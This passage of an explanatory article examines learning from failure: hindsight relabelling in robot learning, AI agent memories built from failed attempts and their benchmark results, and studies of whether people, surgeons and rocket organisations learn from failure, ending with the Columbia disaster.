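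The program has to learn what "close" means, since two points on either side of a wall may be near each other on a map but far apart for a robot. It treats positions as close if the robot passed through them within about five steps of each other. Pairs from further apart in an attempt, or from different attempts, are its examples of positions that are not close. If the program then estimates a 5 percent chance that the final position is close to the original goal, training shifts the estimate for the robot's moves towards 5 percent. Moves near the end of the attempt count most.

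The table gives the average final distance from the goal (lower is better) in four simulated tasks. The areas are between 1 and 2.4 units wide.

| Task | Relabelling with negative feedback | Imitating relabelled attempts only | Hindsight experience replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open area | 0.085 | 0.187 | 0.066 |
| Area with an obstacle | 0.152 | 0.341 | 0.299 |
| Four connected rooms | 0.495 | 0.781 | 0.658 |
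| Pushing an object | 0.078 | 0.306 | 0.463 |

Negative feedback helped most in the harder tasks, but hindsight experience replay did slightly better in the open area. On a simple reaching task with a robot arm, imitation alone ended closer to the goal (0.013 compared with 0.036). The comparison may also understate how well hindsight experience replay works, because Zhang and colleagues gave it a distance-based reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that such rewards stopped their robot arm from learning.

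Zhang and colleagues also tested each kind of feedback separately in the area with an obstacle. The program got stuck with only relabelled goals, improved slowly with only negative feedback, and did best with both. Relabelled goals helped most early in training, when the robot rarely reached its original goals and needed successful examples. Negative feedback became more important later.

To test whether the program could break a bad habit, the researchers first trained it briefly to move right, whatever its goal. It recovered almost completely when it received negative feedback, but not when it only imitated relabelled attempts. In another test, they moved the goals to the opposite room after 20,000 attempts. Performance dropped, then returned to its earlier level.

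This program learns from a failed attempt both as a failure and as a success, but it doesn't learn why the attempt failed. Zhang and colleagues point out that the cause could be a bad move, a faulty motor or an impossible goal. If a faulty motor was the cause, the program may learn to avoid a good move.

### Mistaking luck for skill

Relabelling can also give an action credit for a lucky result. For example, a machine might have two buttons and two lamps. The coin button has no penalty and is equally likely to light the green lamp or the red one. The steady button always lights the green lamp but deducts 4 points. If lighting the green lamp is worth 10 points, the coin button scores 5 points on average and the steady button scores 6.

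A learner tries to light the green lamp by pressing each button 100 times. The coin button lights it 50 times. Relabelling changes the goal of the other 50 presses to lighting the red lamp. If the learner keeps only the relabelled records, the coin button appears to light the green lamp every time, because its failures are now recorded as successes at lighting the red one.

| Records that the learner uses | Coin button's apparent success rate for green | Estimated value of coin button | Estimated value of steady button |
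|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled copies only | 50 of 50 (100%) | 10 | 6 |
| Original records and relabelled copies | 100 of 150 (67%) | 6.7 | 6 |
| Every press, scored for green | 50 of 100 (50%) | 5 | 6 |

Keeping the original records, as hindsight experience replay does, reduces the error, but in this example the error is still large enough to make the learner choose the wrong button. The error disappears if the learner chooses the goal without looking at the result and then counts both successes and failures.

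Taking substitute goals from unrelated attempts avoids the bias, but most attempts will fail to reach those goals, which brings back the original problem of too few successes. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried this method for other reasons, and it worked worse than their other ways of choosing goals.

Another way is to score every attempt for every goal. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) do this in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* to get more information from each attempt, but it also removes this bias. In their example, a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist succeeds at reaching the dentist and fails at reaching the office, and the learner can use both facts.

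Scoring each goal separately would be slow, so Matthews and colleagues' neural network produces estimates for all goals at once. In a computer game with 512 goals, this was only 34 percent slower than learning about one goal at a time, while separate scoring would have been 264 times slower than their method. The network did worse than ordinary methods on some easy goals, which they fixed by pairing it with a network that focuses on the current goal. The method needs a list of goals, which a robot that follows spoken or written instructions doesn't have, because people can ask it for almost anything.

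Scoring a whole group of attempts under the same new goal can help such a robot. If Learning from Hindsight relabelled one of eight presses of the coin button with red as the goal, it would also score the other seven for red. On average, about half of the eight would count as successes, which is close to the true rate. AgentHER has no such protection, because its two models check only whether an attempt satisfied the new request, which a lucky guess can do.

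Repeating the attempt is a more direct test, and BREW does this when its agent tries the new task from the beginning. One repetition is a weak test, since the coin button would pass it half the time. It would pass five in a row only about 3 percent of the time, but five repetitions take five times as long, which may be impractical for a physical robot.

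## When does a record of failures help a machine, and when does it harm it?

BREW's collection of written advice is one example of an agent memory. Without a memory, an AI agent starts every task as if it were its first.

Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent how much they spent in March. The agent adds up the orders on the first page of the order history and misses those on the second. A language model then reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded. If it judges that the attempt failed, a model writes a short lesson, such as "order histories can run over several pages, so look for a next page before adding up". When another customer asks how many orders they have cancelled, the system searches its memory for lessons from similar tasks and adds this one to the agent's instructions.

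Each of these steps can go wrong. The judge may accept the wrong total, the lesson may be based on the wrong cause, the search may return a lesson that doesn't apply, or the agent may overapply a good lesson. Researchers have found examples of all four.

### The same failures in three memories

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a memory that works this way and compared it with two others, Synapse and AWM. They built each memory once from successful attempts only and once from both successful and failed attempts. They tested the memories on 187 tasks in the online shop of WebArena, the practice websites that Ding also used. An agent without a memory completed 39.0 percent of the tasks.

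| Memory | What it stores | Successes only | Successes and failures | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse | Full records of attempts | 40.6% | 41.7% | +2 |
| AWM | Step-by-step routines | 44.4% | 42.2% | −4 |
| ReasoningBank | Short written lessons | 46.5% | 49.7% | +6 |

In *Agent Workflow Memory* (AWM) by Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), each routine consists of a goal and a list of steps, and each step has a description of the page, a reason and an action. A model replaces details such as "dry cat food" with a blank for any product. New routines can build on old ones, so an agent that has learned to find a place on a map can use that routine as the first part of finding the place's zip code.

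This format has no place for a warning. If AWM stored the agent's attempt at the March total, the recipe would omit the second page but look like every other recipe. Any routine built on it could repeat the mistake.

Synapse keeps the whole record of each attempt. The record of a failed attempt still shows where the order history is and how the search box works, but the agent has to separate this useful information from the mistake. That may be why adding failures made so little difference. ReasoningBank stores a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. It handles successes and failures differently, turning a failed attempt into advice about what to avoid.

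These explanations are plausible, but the differences are small. ReasoningBank completed 20 more tasks than the agent without a memory, and 14 of those 20 came from lessons about successes alone. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, ran ReasoningBank three times on the same shop with a different model, GPT-5.4-mini. The best run completed 14 more tasks than the worst (29.4 versus 21.9 percent), so a difference of two, four or six tasks could be chance.

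### Training on failed attempts

An agent can also learn from failures through training. The two models in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, which imitated 2,500 failed attempts at computer tasks, have 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Their scores before that training show whether the failures did any harm:

| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
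|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| 2,500 failed attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 16.1% |
| 1,700 successful attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2, without error messages | 7.9% | 19.1% |
| 8,100 successful attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The failed attempts harmed neither model. The larger one improved almost fivefold, while the smaller one gained one point, which could be chance. Still, both models learned more from successful attempts, even when there were fewer of them.

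The researchers think the larger model picked up the habit of inspecting files, acting and then checking the result. They measured one part of this habit by counting how often the agent looked at a file or folder before acting on it. It did so for 14.1 percent of its actions in the failed attempts and 13.4 percent in the successful ones, so the habit was still present in the failed attempts.

Two other experiments support this explanation. In one, the 8,100 successful attempts still included the inspection commands, but the larger model was not trained to imitate them, and its score fell from 20.6 to 13.8 percent. In the other, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6, which normally inspects much less, to look carefully before changing anything. The larger model scored 19.5 percent after training on these attempts, compared with 15.4 percent after training on Claude's usual ones. A model can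 therefore learn good working habits from an attempt that failed.

### Where lessons from failures help most

Lessons from failures seem to help most when an agent has to search for something. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on a simulated phone with 12 apps. In some tasks the agent had to find information, and in others it had to carry out several actions. The agent wrote lessons from 244 practice tasks, then took a test with the same apps but different contacts, files and appointments.

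| Lessons in memory | Finding information | Carrying out actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 43.1% |
| From successes only | 47.6% | 52.1% |
| From failures only | 67.9% | 50.0% |
| From both | 60.7% | 51.4% |

Allard and colleagues explain that failures rule out poor ways of searching, while successes supply sequences of actions that work. The result on search resembles the bag of marbles described above, where each miss leaves fewer places to look. An agent that has to email everyone at a meeting gains more from a procedure that works, such as looking up each person's address before writing the email, than from a record of failures.

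The test had only 28 search tasks, and the agent tried each three times. Lessons from failures added 12 successes in those 84 attempts. On the action tasks, lessons from successes and lessons from failures differed by just 3 of 144 attempts, so the study gives little reason to prefer either kind for those tasks.

The agent ran on GPT-5-mini, but a stronger model, GPT-5.2, chose which lessons it saw. The agent without a memory had no such help. GPT-5.2's choices don't seem to explain most of the gain, because randomly chosen lessons also helped. The average of the two success rates was 48.3 percent without lessons, 53.8 percent with the best number of randomly chosen lessons, and 56.1 percent with lessons that GPT-5.2 chose.

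### More gains and more regressions

A memory can raise an agent's average score while making it fail at tasks it could already do. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks without a memory. With one, it completes 20 of the 30 tasks it used to fail but fails 7 of the 70 it used to complete. Its total rises to 83, but the total alone doesn't show the seven new failures.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures help and harm separately. The agent now completes 67 percent of the tasks it previously failed (gain) and fails 10 percent of the tasks it previously completed (regression).

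One study tested memories built from successes only, failures only or both in two simulated worlds. In PlanCraft an agent crafts objects from the game Minecraft, and in ScienceWorld it carries out simple science experiments. In both worlds, lessons from failures alone gave better results than lessons from successes alone, and memories with both did best. But lessons from failures alone also produced the most regressions, 9.3 percent in PlanCraft and 9.4 percent in ScienceWorld.

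Some of these regressions would have happened without the memory, because agents don't behave exactly the same way every time. When Lee and colleagues ran the agent again without a memory, it failed an average of 9.7 percent of the tasks it had usually completed before, across eight test sets. So the experiment shows that lessons from failures are riskier than other lessons, but not that they are worse than having no memory.

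A separate analysis looked for the causes. The researchers collected 355 cases in which an agent with a memory failed a task that it had completed three times out of three without one. An automatic judge found that the agent had followed a stored lesson into the failure in 184 of them:

- In 70 cases the lesson was wrong.
- In 41 it was right but didn't apply to the task.
- In 45 the agent misused a lesson that did apply.
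- In 28 the memory contained a better lesson.

In one of these cases, a friend texted to ask the user to order some socks and request the money for them. The agent did both. It then retrieved a lesson about replying to people who ask for information by text and sent the friend a confirmation nobody had asked for, which counted as a failure on the test.

Wrong lessons arise even when the system is given the correct result of each attempt, as it was in this study. An attempt may contain dozens of actions but gets only one label. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* that an agent may fail at step 15 because of a decision at step 3. The label doesn't show which action mattered, so the model that writes the lesson may pick the wrong one.

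A machine can also draw the wrong lesson from a success. In a household simulation, a memory built only from successful attempts stored the rule that an agent can examine an object by leaving it beside a lit lamp. The agent has to hold the object, as it had in the earlier attempt, but the rule left this out. An agent that followed the rule turned on the lamp, left a vase on the desk and stopped too soon.

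### A plain agent with a similar budget

An agent also uses tokens to write, find and read the lessons in its memory. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process, and their number largely determines what the models cost to run. An agent without a memory could use the same tokens to keep trying for longer.

Hajimiri and colleagues tested this on four WebArena sites. They let agents with a memory take up to 10 steps per task and a plain agent up to 15. They also removed duplicated text from the pages that the plain agent saw, which saved tokens but didn't cause the plain agent's advantage. They included a third kind of memory, ASI (agent skill induction), which turns successful attempts into small computer programs. The table gives average success rates over three runs, with thousands of tokens per task in brackets.

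| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44.8% (74) | 32.7% (90) | 42.1% (96) |
| With AWM | 39.3% (99) | 27.0% (89) | 38.0% (115) |
| With ASI | 41.0% (107) | 29.0% (100) | 40.2% (126) |
| With ReasoningBank | 39.3% (83) | 24.6% (81) | 37.0% (102) |

The plain agent had the highest average with every model. With GPT-5.4-mini it used slightly more tokens than AWM and ReasoningBank, so the budgets did not match exactly, but with the other two models it used the fewest tokens.

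The extra steps are only part of the explanation. Hajimiri and colleagues also ran the plain agent with Gemini 3 Flash under the same 10-step limit as the agents with memories. Its success rate, weighted by the number of tasks on each site, was 41.4 percent, still slightly higher than with any of the three memories. On average, the memories gave this agent no advantage, even before counting their cost.

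This is a serious problem for the earlier claims. Ouyang and colleagues had found that ReasoningBank raised success in the shop from 39.0 to 49.7 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the later study, which used Gemini 3 Flash, ReasoningBank reached 45.5 percent and the plain agent with 10 steps reached 45.8. The two studies used different evaluation programs, so the later one is not an exact repetition, but ReasoningBank no longer had an advantage.

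Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that newer models already have many of the skills that memories used to supply. This fits AWM's original study, in which AWM raised the much older GPT-4's success on WebArena from 15.0 to 35.5 percent. But if so, memories should have helped GPT-5.4-mini most, since it is the weakest of the three newer models. Instead, ReasoningBank fell furthest behind the plain agent when both used GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers think that weaker models write worse lessons and are worse at ignoring them. Both explanations may be true, but together they could explain almost any result.

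The study didn't compare memories with and without failures, so it can't show whether failures belong in a memory. Including them may improve ReasoningBank even if ReasoningBank isn't worth its cost. Most of the tasks were also self-contained, and a memory should help more when later tasks depend on earlier ones, as they often do in an office. On a set of business software tasks, ReasoningBank and the plain agent tied at 55.6 percent.

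The budget argument also applies less directly to Allard and colleagues or Lee and colleagues, who built their memories in advance and could spread that work over many later tasks. But neither group reports giving the plain agent a larger budget, so part of their gains might disappear if it had one.

### Failures recorded as successes

Hajimiri and colleagues also checked what the memories contained. ReasoningBank's judge had marked an average of 96 of the 187 shopping attempts with Gemini 3 Flash as successful, but 52.9 percent of those had failed. With GPT-5.4-mini the proportion was 59.5 percent. Many of the attempts marked as failures had really succeeded. Combining the published percentages gives approximately these numbers:

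| Verdict and real outcome | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Judged a success, really a success | 45 | 27 |
| Judged a success, really a failure | 51 | 40 |
| Judged a failure, really a success | 37 | 22 |
| Judged a failure, really a failure | 54 | 98 |
| Correct verdicts | 53% | 67% |

With Gemini 3 Flash, the judge did barely better than chance, so the memory contained advice to repeat what had failed and warnings against what had worked. Unlike in hindsight relabelling, the goal stays the same, so it is false to label a failed attempt a "success".

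A smarter judge might not solve the problem, because the judge gets only the agent's written reasoning and answer, and sometimes the last page. If the agent reports a total for March, the judge can't tell whether the agent opened every page of the order history or made the number up. Showing the judge every page could take hundreds of thousands of tokens per attempt, which would often cost more than the attempt itself.

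Such errors also cast doubt on the first experiment in this section. Ouyang and colleagues found that their judge was 72.7 percent accurate, so the memories built from "successes only" probably already contained failures. AWM's drop from 44.4 to 42.2 percent would then reflect adding more failures to a memory that already had some.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the judge's accuracy matters. They gave ReasoningBank deliberately wrong labels at different rates, and its success rate hardly changed while the judge was between 70 and 90 percent accurate. Both of the later accuracy figures are below that range. The result is a little strange, since a system that relies on identifying failures correctly should do worse when more of its labels are wrong. Perhaps many lessons are useful whatever their label. For example, "Look for a next page" is good advice whether it comes from an agent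 that did so or one that forgot.

False labels should do more harm in AWM, which stores procedures to follow. Results with Gemini 3 Flash on three of the sites fit this expectation:

| Site | Routines written after failed attempts | Plain agent, 10 steps | Agent with AWM, 10 steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion forum | 11% | 45.3% | 47.5% | +2.2 |
| Shop administration | 42% | 48.7% | 47.4% | −1.3 |
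| Shop | 50% | 45.8% | 41.2% | −4.6 |

Across the three sites, AWM did worse compared with the plain agent when more of its routines came from failures. Three sites are too few to establish a cause, and they differ in other ways. A routine from a genuine success can also mislead an agent. In one task, a customer wanted the highest-rated ceiling light that cost more than $1,000. AWM supplied a routine for buying the highest-rated product, which was to sort by rating and choose the first result. The agent followed it and bought the wrong light, because the routine had no step for checking the price or handling ties.

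### Checking a lesson against its source

One remedy is to keep the evidence behind each lesson. WikiTrace, a system by Lee and colleagues, links each lesson to a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed, and to the full record of that attempt. The agent starts with all the lessons and is instructed to open a lesson's source when the lesson lacks a detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failure.

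In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed attempt ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. An agent that had only the lessons followed the first and failed. The agent with WikiTrace opened the record of a successful attempt, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task.

The agent averaged 79.5 over eight test sets without a memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with lessons and evidence. Regression fell from 6.5 to 4.5 percent, and the cost per task rose by 17 percent. When the memory contained only lessons from failures, evidence lowered regression from 9.3 to 7.1 percent in PlanCraft but only from 9.4 to 8.9 percent in ScienceWorld. With three attempts at each of the 71 ScienceWorld tasks, that last difference would be a single attempt.

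Old records seem most useful once something has gone wrong. When an agent opened them because of a problem or a doubt, it scored 10.4 points higher than the agent with lessons alone. When it opened them as a precaution, it scored 3.7 points higher. The agent chose when to look, though, so the two groups of tasks may differ in other ways.

WikiTrace's labels were all correct, but a system that relies on a judge would have some wrong ones. With ReasoningBank's judge, many lessons from failures would be labelled "success", and the agent would have less reason to check them. Correct labels aren't enough, though. When Lee and colleagues gave ReasoningBank the true outcomes, it scored 81.7, only 2.2 points more than the agent without a memory.

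### Storing only repairs that worked

Another remedy is to store a lesson only after it has helped. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that monitors an agent's last few steps for signs of trouble, such as repeating the same search. When it finds a problem, it looks up at most five lessons about that kind of failure and uses them to advise the agent. It then follows the next ten steps and stores a new lesson only if the agent starts making progress again.

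Fang and colleagues give an example of what an agent can learn from such a repair. The agent tries to check out, gets an error because it has no payment method, adds one and succeeds. The second try confirms the cause of the first failure, so the lesson doesn't depend on a guess.

In Ji and colleagues' experiments, Sentry's average score on a shopping test called WebShop fell from 0.468 to 0.343 out of 1 when it stored lessons without checking whether the agent had recovered. Sentry also relies on a language model as its judge, but that model has the narrower task of deciding whether the agent has stopped repeating itself and started to make progress. Human reviewers agreed with its decisions about recovery 81.8 percent of the time.

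Sentry also hides its lessons until the agent needs them. "If repeated searches find nothing, broaden the query" is good advice for an agent that is stuck, but it can distract one that has already found the right product. Ji and colleagues saw an agent with such rules in its instructions find a matching item, keep comparing alternatives and never buy anything. To test this more carefully, they used lessons from 50 tasks on 50 new ones. WebShop gives a score from 0 to 1, and the other test measures the share of steps completed on recorded websites:

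| Setup | WebShop | Recorded websites |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| Sentry with no stored lessons | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Lessons shown only after a matching failure | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| The same lessons also always in view | 0.296 | 0.599 |
| Lessons shown only after a matching failure, with new ones added | 0.495 | 0.729 |

When the lessons were kept in view, the agent lost more than half of the gain from them on WebShop and almost half on the recorded websites. In ACE, a different memory, removing all the lessons about failures raised the WebShop score from 0.335 to 0.391.

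WikiTrace is a counterexample, because its agent sees every lesson from the start and still improves greatly. The models may explain the difference, since Ji and colleagues mainly used a small one with 9 billion parameters. WikiTrace's lessons also state when they apply, which could make them easier to ignore at other times. Testing both ways of showing lessons with the same model and the same lessons could settle this.

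Because Sentry is cautious, it learns nothing from a failure that the agent can't repair. Allard and colleagues' results suggest that such failures can be useful, at least for searching. Sentry also used 54 percent more tokens than the plain agent, and Ji and colleagues don't report giving the plain agent those extra tokens.

They did run a more direct test of Sentry's advice. At 200 points where Sentry was about to step in, they copied the agent and its situation, gave the advice to one copy and let the other continue without it. The copy with advice finished with a higher score in 74 pairs and a lower one in 25, and the other 101 pairs tied.

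## Do people and organisations learn from failure?

An AI agent's memory goes wrong when a judge mistakes a failure for a success. People usually know when they have failed, but they may prefer not to think about it. *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), by the psychologists Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach, reports five experiments with 1,674 participants that tested how much people learn from hearing that they were wrong.

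In one experiment, a participant sees two symbols from an invented script and guesses which one means an animal. The program then tells her, at random, that she is correct or incorrect. Since there are only two symbols, either message gives her the answer. Later she sees the same pair and has to say which symbol means a lifeless object. Suppose her first guess was the left symbol. The object is then the right symbol if she was told "correct", and the left symbol if she was told "incorrect".

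According to Chicago Booth, Fishbach's business school, participants got 80 percent of the later questions right after hearing that they were correct, and 59 percent after hearing that they were incorrect. Telemarketers scored 62 and 48 percent on a similar test about customer service. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the telemarketers seem to have learned nothing from their mistakes. In their review *You Think Failure is Hard?* (2022), Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach add that the gap remained when participants could earn a bonus 900 percent larger than their basic payment.

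Their explanation is that failure hurts people's self-esteem, so they stop paying attention. Participants who were told they were wrong reported lower self-esteem. They also remembered fewer of their own answers than participants who got no feedback. In the last experiment, some participants watched another person play instead of playing themselves, and these observers learned as much from that person's failures as from the successes.

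### A flaw in the test

Spiller (2025), in *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*, argues that the scoring could produce this gap even if people learn equally well from both messages. Suppose a participant ignores the feedback but thinks that the left-hand symbol looks like an animal. In the second round she will again treat it as the animal and pick the right-hand symbol as the object. Her answer counts as correct if the first message was "correct" and as wrong if it was "incorrect", so she appears to have learned from success even though she learned nothing from either message.

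To show how large this effect can be, Spiller gave 395 people the test without any feedback. He randomly assigned them to a "success" or a "failure" group only after they had finished. The success group scored 86 percent and the failure group 11 percent, though nobody had succeeded, failed or learned anything. In further experiments with real feedback, he used symbols that led people to pick the same one in both rounds. This reversed the gap, so that people seemed to learn less from success.

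Spiller's model makes it possible to work out what the original scores could mean. If L is the share of answers that people learn and c is the share of the other answers that are consistent with their first guess, the expected score is L + (1 − L)c after success and L + (1 − L)(1 − c) after failure. Scores of 80 and 59 percent then fit very different amounts of learning:

| Consistent answers among those not learned | Learned from success | Learned from failure |
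|---|---|---|
| 50% (random guessing) | 60% | 18% |
| 67% | 39% | 39% |
| 75% | 20% | 45% |

The first row roughly matches the original interpretation. In the last row, people learn more than twice as much from failure as from success. We can't tell from the scores alone which row is right. We also can't simply apply the 88 percent consistency that Spiller measured to the original experiment, because the score after success would then have been at least 88 percent.

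The result for observers doesn't settle the matter either. It fits the self-esteem explanation, but it also fits the consistency explanation, because a person who only watches has made no guess to be consistent with. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach replied in print that consistency explains the gap in some tests but not in their original one, where people had no reason to stick to a first intuition after learning something new. More recently, Fishbach (2026) wrote in *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* that the tendency to stay consistent and the tendency to tune out are both obstacles in the test. This seems to concede at least part of Spiller's point.

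Other researchers have repeated the experiment successfully, but with the same kind of scoring, so their results can't rule out his explanation. They do show that the gap depends on the situation. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, ran two experiments with 260 people each. In the first, some participants started with $0.50 and gained $0.50 for each correct answer, while others started with $2.00 and lost $0.50 for each wrong one. The same score earned the same amount in both groups, but the gap was large among those who stood to gain and too small to be statistically significant among those who stood to lose. People who stood to lose money did better after failure, but they also seem to have done worse after success.

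In the second experiment, some participants also saw the correct answer after each guess. The gap was less than half as large for them, but that reduction could be due to chance. *Learning from failure* (2024), by Gok and Fyfe, reports six more experiments with 1,306 people, most of which found the gap again. It disappeared when the symbols followed a rule and participants got a short explanation of the rule after the feedback. In some conditions, people who had failed then learned new material better than those who had succeeded. Their situation is much like that of a student who fails a practice exam and then gets a lesson on fractions.

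### Compared with what?

Fishbach's review concludes that people learn less from failure than from success, but more from failure than from passive study. For example, learners who try to answer a question before seeing the answer remember more than those who see both together. So the student may learn less from the failed practice exam than she would have from a good result, but more than she would have from an evening of rereading her notes.

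People expect more from failure than this. *The exaggerated benefits of failure* (Eskreis-Winkler, Woolley and colleagues, 2024) reports 11 studies of such expectations, and Kellogg Insight's *Why We Shouldn’t Romanticize Failure* (2024) describes several of them. Participants guessed that 58 percent of law graduates who fail the bar exam pass at the second attempt, but only 35 percent do. Oncology nurses predicted that 86 percent of their colleagues would learn the right answer after getting a quiz question wrong, but only about half answered correctly when they took the quiz again.

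Both comparisons show that people are too optimistic, but neither measures learning very well. The nurses chose between two answers, so consistency could have lowered their scores as it did in the symbol test. Graduates who fail the bar exam were presumably weaker than average, so 35 percent might be much better than their chances the first time. The optimism does harm whether or not people learn from failure. In another of the studies, people were more willing to spend tax money on addiction programmes after learning that only 9 percent of people new to recovery avoid a relapse in the first year.

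A better comparison comes from research by Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, cited by Kellogg Insight, on scientists who applied for an important grant. They compared applicants just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups had been almost equally good, so the winners' careers show roughly what would have happened to the losers without the rejection. Some of the narrow losers gave up research, but those who stayed went on to have more successful careers than the narrow winners.

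### Surgeons and their colleagues

Heart surgeons also seem to learn better from other people's failures than from their own. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) followed 71 surgeons for ten years, from around the time they took up a new, less invasive kind of operation. They performed more than 6,500 of these operations, and an operation counted as a failure if the patient died. Surgeons' later results improved more with their own past successes than with their own past failures. However, the failures of colleagues at the same hospital were associated with more improvement than those colleagues' successes.

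KC and colleagues attribute this to how people assign blame. A surgeon whose patient dies can point to how ill the patient was, sometimes correctly, but when a colleague's patient dies, she is more likely to suspect an error and think about how to avoid it. Surgeons learned more from their own failures if they had many past successes or their colleagues had many failures. Perhaps a surgeon who has seen others fail finds it easier to admit that she could have done something differently.

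Hospital records can't show what a surgeon was thinking, but the statistics have a more serious problem. Most studies of this kind count earlier successes and failures, then estimate how each count is related to the risk of failing next time. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tried this method on 1,000 simulated attempts that each had the same 1 percent risk of failure, so there was no learning to find. In their example, which happened to contain six failures, the method still estimated that each failure lowered the risk of another by about 3 percentage points, three times the actual risk.

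The error comes from the order of events. Suppose we group the attempts by how many failures came before them. The first group ends with the first failure, the second group ends with the second failure, and so on. The count of successes in each group is highest when the failure occurs, so successes appear to make failure more likely. Over all 1,000 attempts the risk doesn't rise, so the method offsets this apparent effect by estimating that failures lower the risk. Bennett and Snyder also found that, because the counts keep growing, the usual tests show a significant effect in about half of such random data sets, instead of the intended 5 percent.

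Bennett and Snyder list the study of heart surgeons among those that use this kind of model. But the error makes failures look instructive, so it can't easily explain why KC and colleagues found that surgeons learned *less* from their own failures. It does make the exact estimates hard to trust. The error arises from a surgeon's own sequence of results, so it should matter less for estimates of what she learns from her colleagues.

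Bennett and Snyder suggest testing for learning by checking whether one result affects the next few. In simulated data, this method correctly detects whether learning is present. They applied it to liver transplants and found no direct evidence of learning from failure. In some versions of the analysis, a failed transplant was followed by a higher risk of another failure. Failure may upset surgeons, or the hospital may have had a run of very ill patients.

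Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos (2020), in *The effect of failure on performance over time*, likewise found that recent failures were followed by worse results in heart surgery. The effect was weaker when team members had worked together before, and the researchers suggest putting surgeons into familiar teams after a failure. Lee and Park (2024), in *Giving up learning from failures?*, studied 307 heart surgeons in California and found that learning rises with the first patient deaths and then falls. After some number of deaths, surgeons appear to stop learning from them, perhaps because they no longer believe they can improve. This study also relates results to accumulated failures, so Bennett and Snyder's warning may apply to it.

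### Rockets that fail in public

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations that launch rockets and concluded that organisations learn more effectively from failures than from successes. Their sample covered 4,663 launches by 36 organisations, and 443 of the launches failed, according to *Celebrate Failure Part 1* (2012), a post on the software development blog Winnipeg Agilist. What organisations learned from failures also lasted longer, according to a University of Colorado Denver news release.

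There are good reasons to expect this. An exploding rocket is hard to hide, and its owner usually has to explain to customers or a government what went wrong. A successful launch gives engineers little reason to look for a valve that nearly stuck. However, the study uses the method that Bennett and Snyder tested, and here the method's error favours the study's conclusion. Bennett and Snyder didn't reanalyse the launches, so the result could still be right, but it is much weaker evidence than it first seemed.

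Organisations destroyed by failure are also missing from later data, which can make the survivors look like good learners. Suppose there are 100 rocket companies, of which 50 are good and lose 10 percent of their rockets, 50 are bad and lose 50 percent, and none ever learns anything. Thirty companies fail at their first launch. Investors close the 25 bad ones and keep the five good ones. At the second launch, those five will lose 10 percent of their rockets on average. The 70 companies that succeeded the first time still include 25 bad ones, so they will lose 24 percent. The companies that failed first appear to have learned from failure, but they do better only because investors closed the bad ones.

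This is a serious problem for start-ups, but less so for government space agencies, which can keep operating after many explosions. A fair comparison would have to include the companies that closed, or at least estimate how they would have done if they had continued.

### When a narrow escape looks like a success

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but didn't, usually thanks to luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) found that people often take a near miss as a sign of safety, when it should alert them to a danger before it does any damage.

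In one experiment, participants judged the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and better than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, although everyone had the same information about the odds of damage.

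When nobody knows the odds, a safe trip through a storm is usually only weak evidence that storms are harmless. Suppose a fault has a 1 percent chance of destroying a spacecraft on each flight. The chance that 60 flights will all be safe is still more than half. An organisation that treats those 60 flights as proof of safety may lose a crew on a later one.

When the space shuttle *Columbia* launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts. NASA's original rules had said that the tank must not shed debris that could hit the shuttle, but the accident investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 flights for which they had pictures. As the shuttles kept coming home, managers gradually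 came to see the damage as routine repair work. Three months before *Columbia*'s last launch, foam from the same part of the tank had dented a booster rocket on another shuttle, and NASA kept flying while its engineers investigated.

Each of those flights failed to meet a safety requirement, but NASA in effect treated it as a success. NASA kept the goal of a safe flight and changed what it counted as safe, whereas hindsight relabelling changes the goal itself. The practice resembles the case of the AI memories whose judge marked failed shopping attempts as successful, although NASA's engineers had evidence of the failure in photographs of the foam.

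The reaction to the disaster was very different. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* describes how a commission went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews within months. When shuttles returned to space in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off again and missed the shuttle. This time NASA treated the near miss as a failure, stopped further flights for almost a year and removed the part of the insulation the foam had come from.

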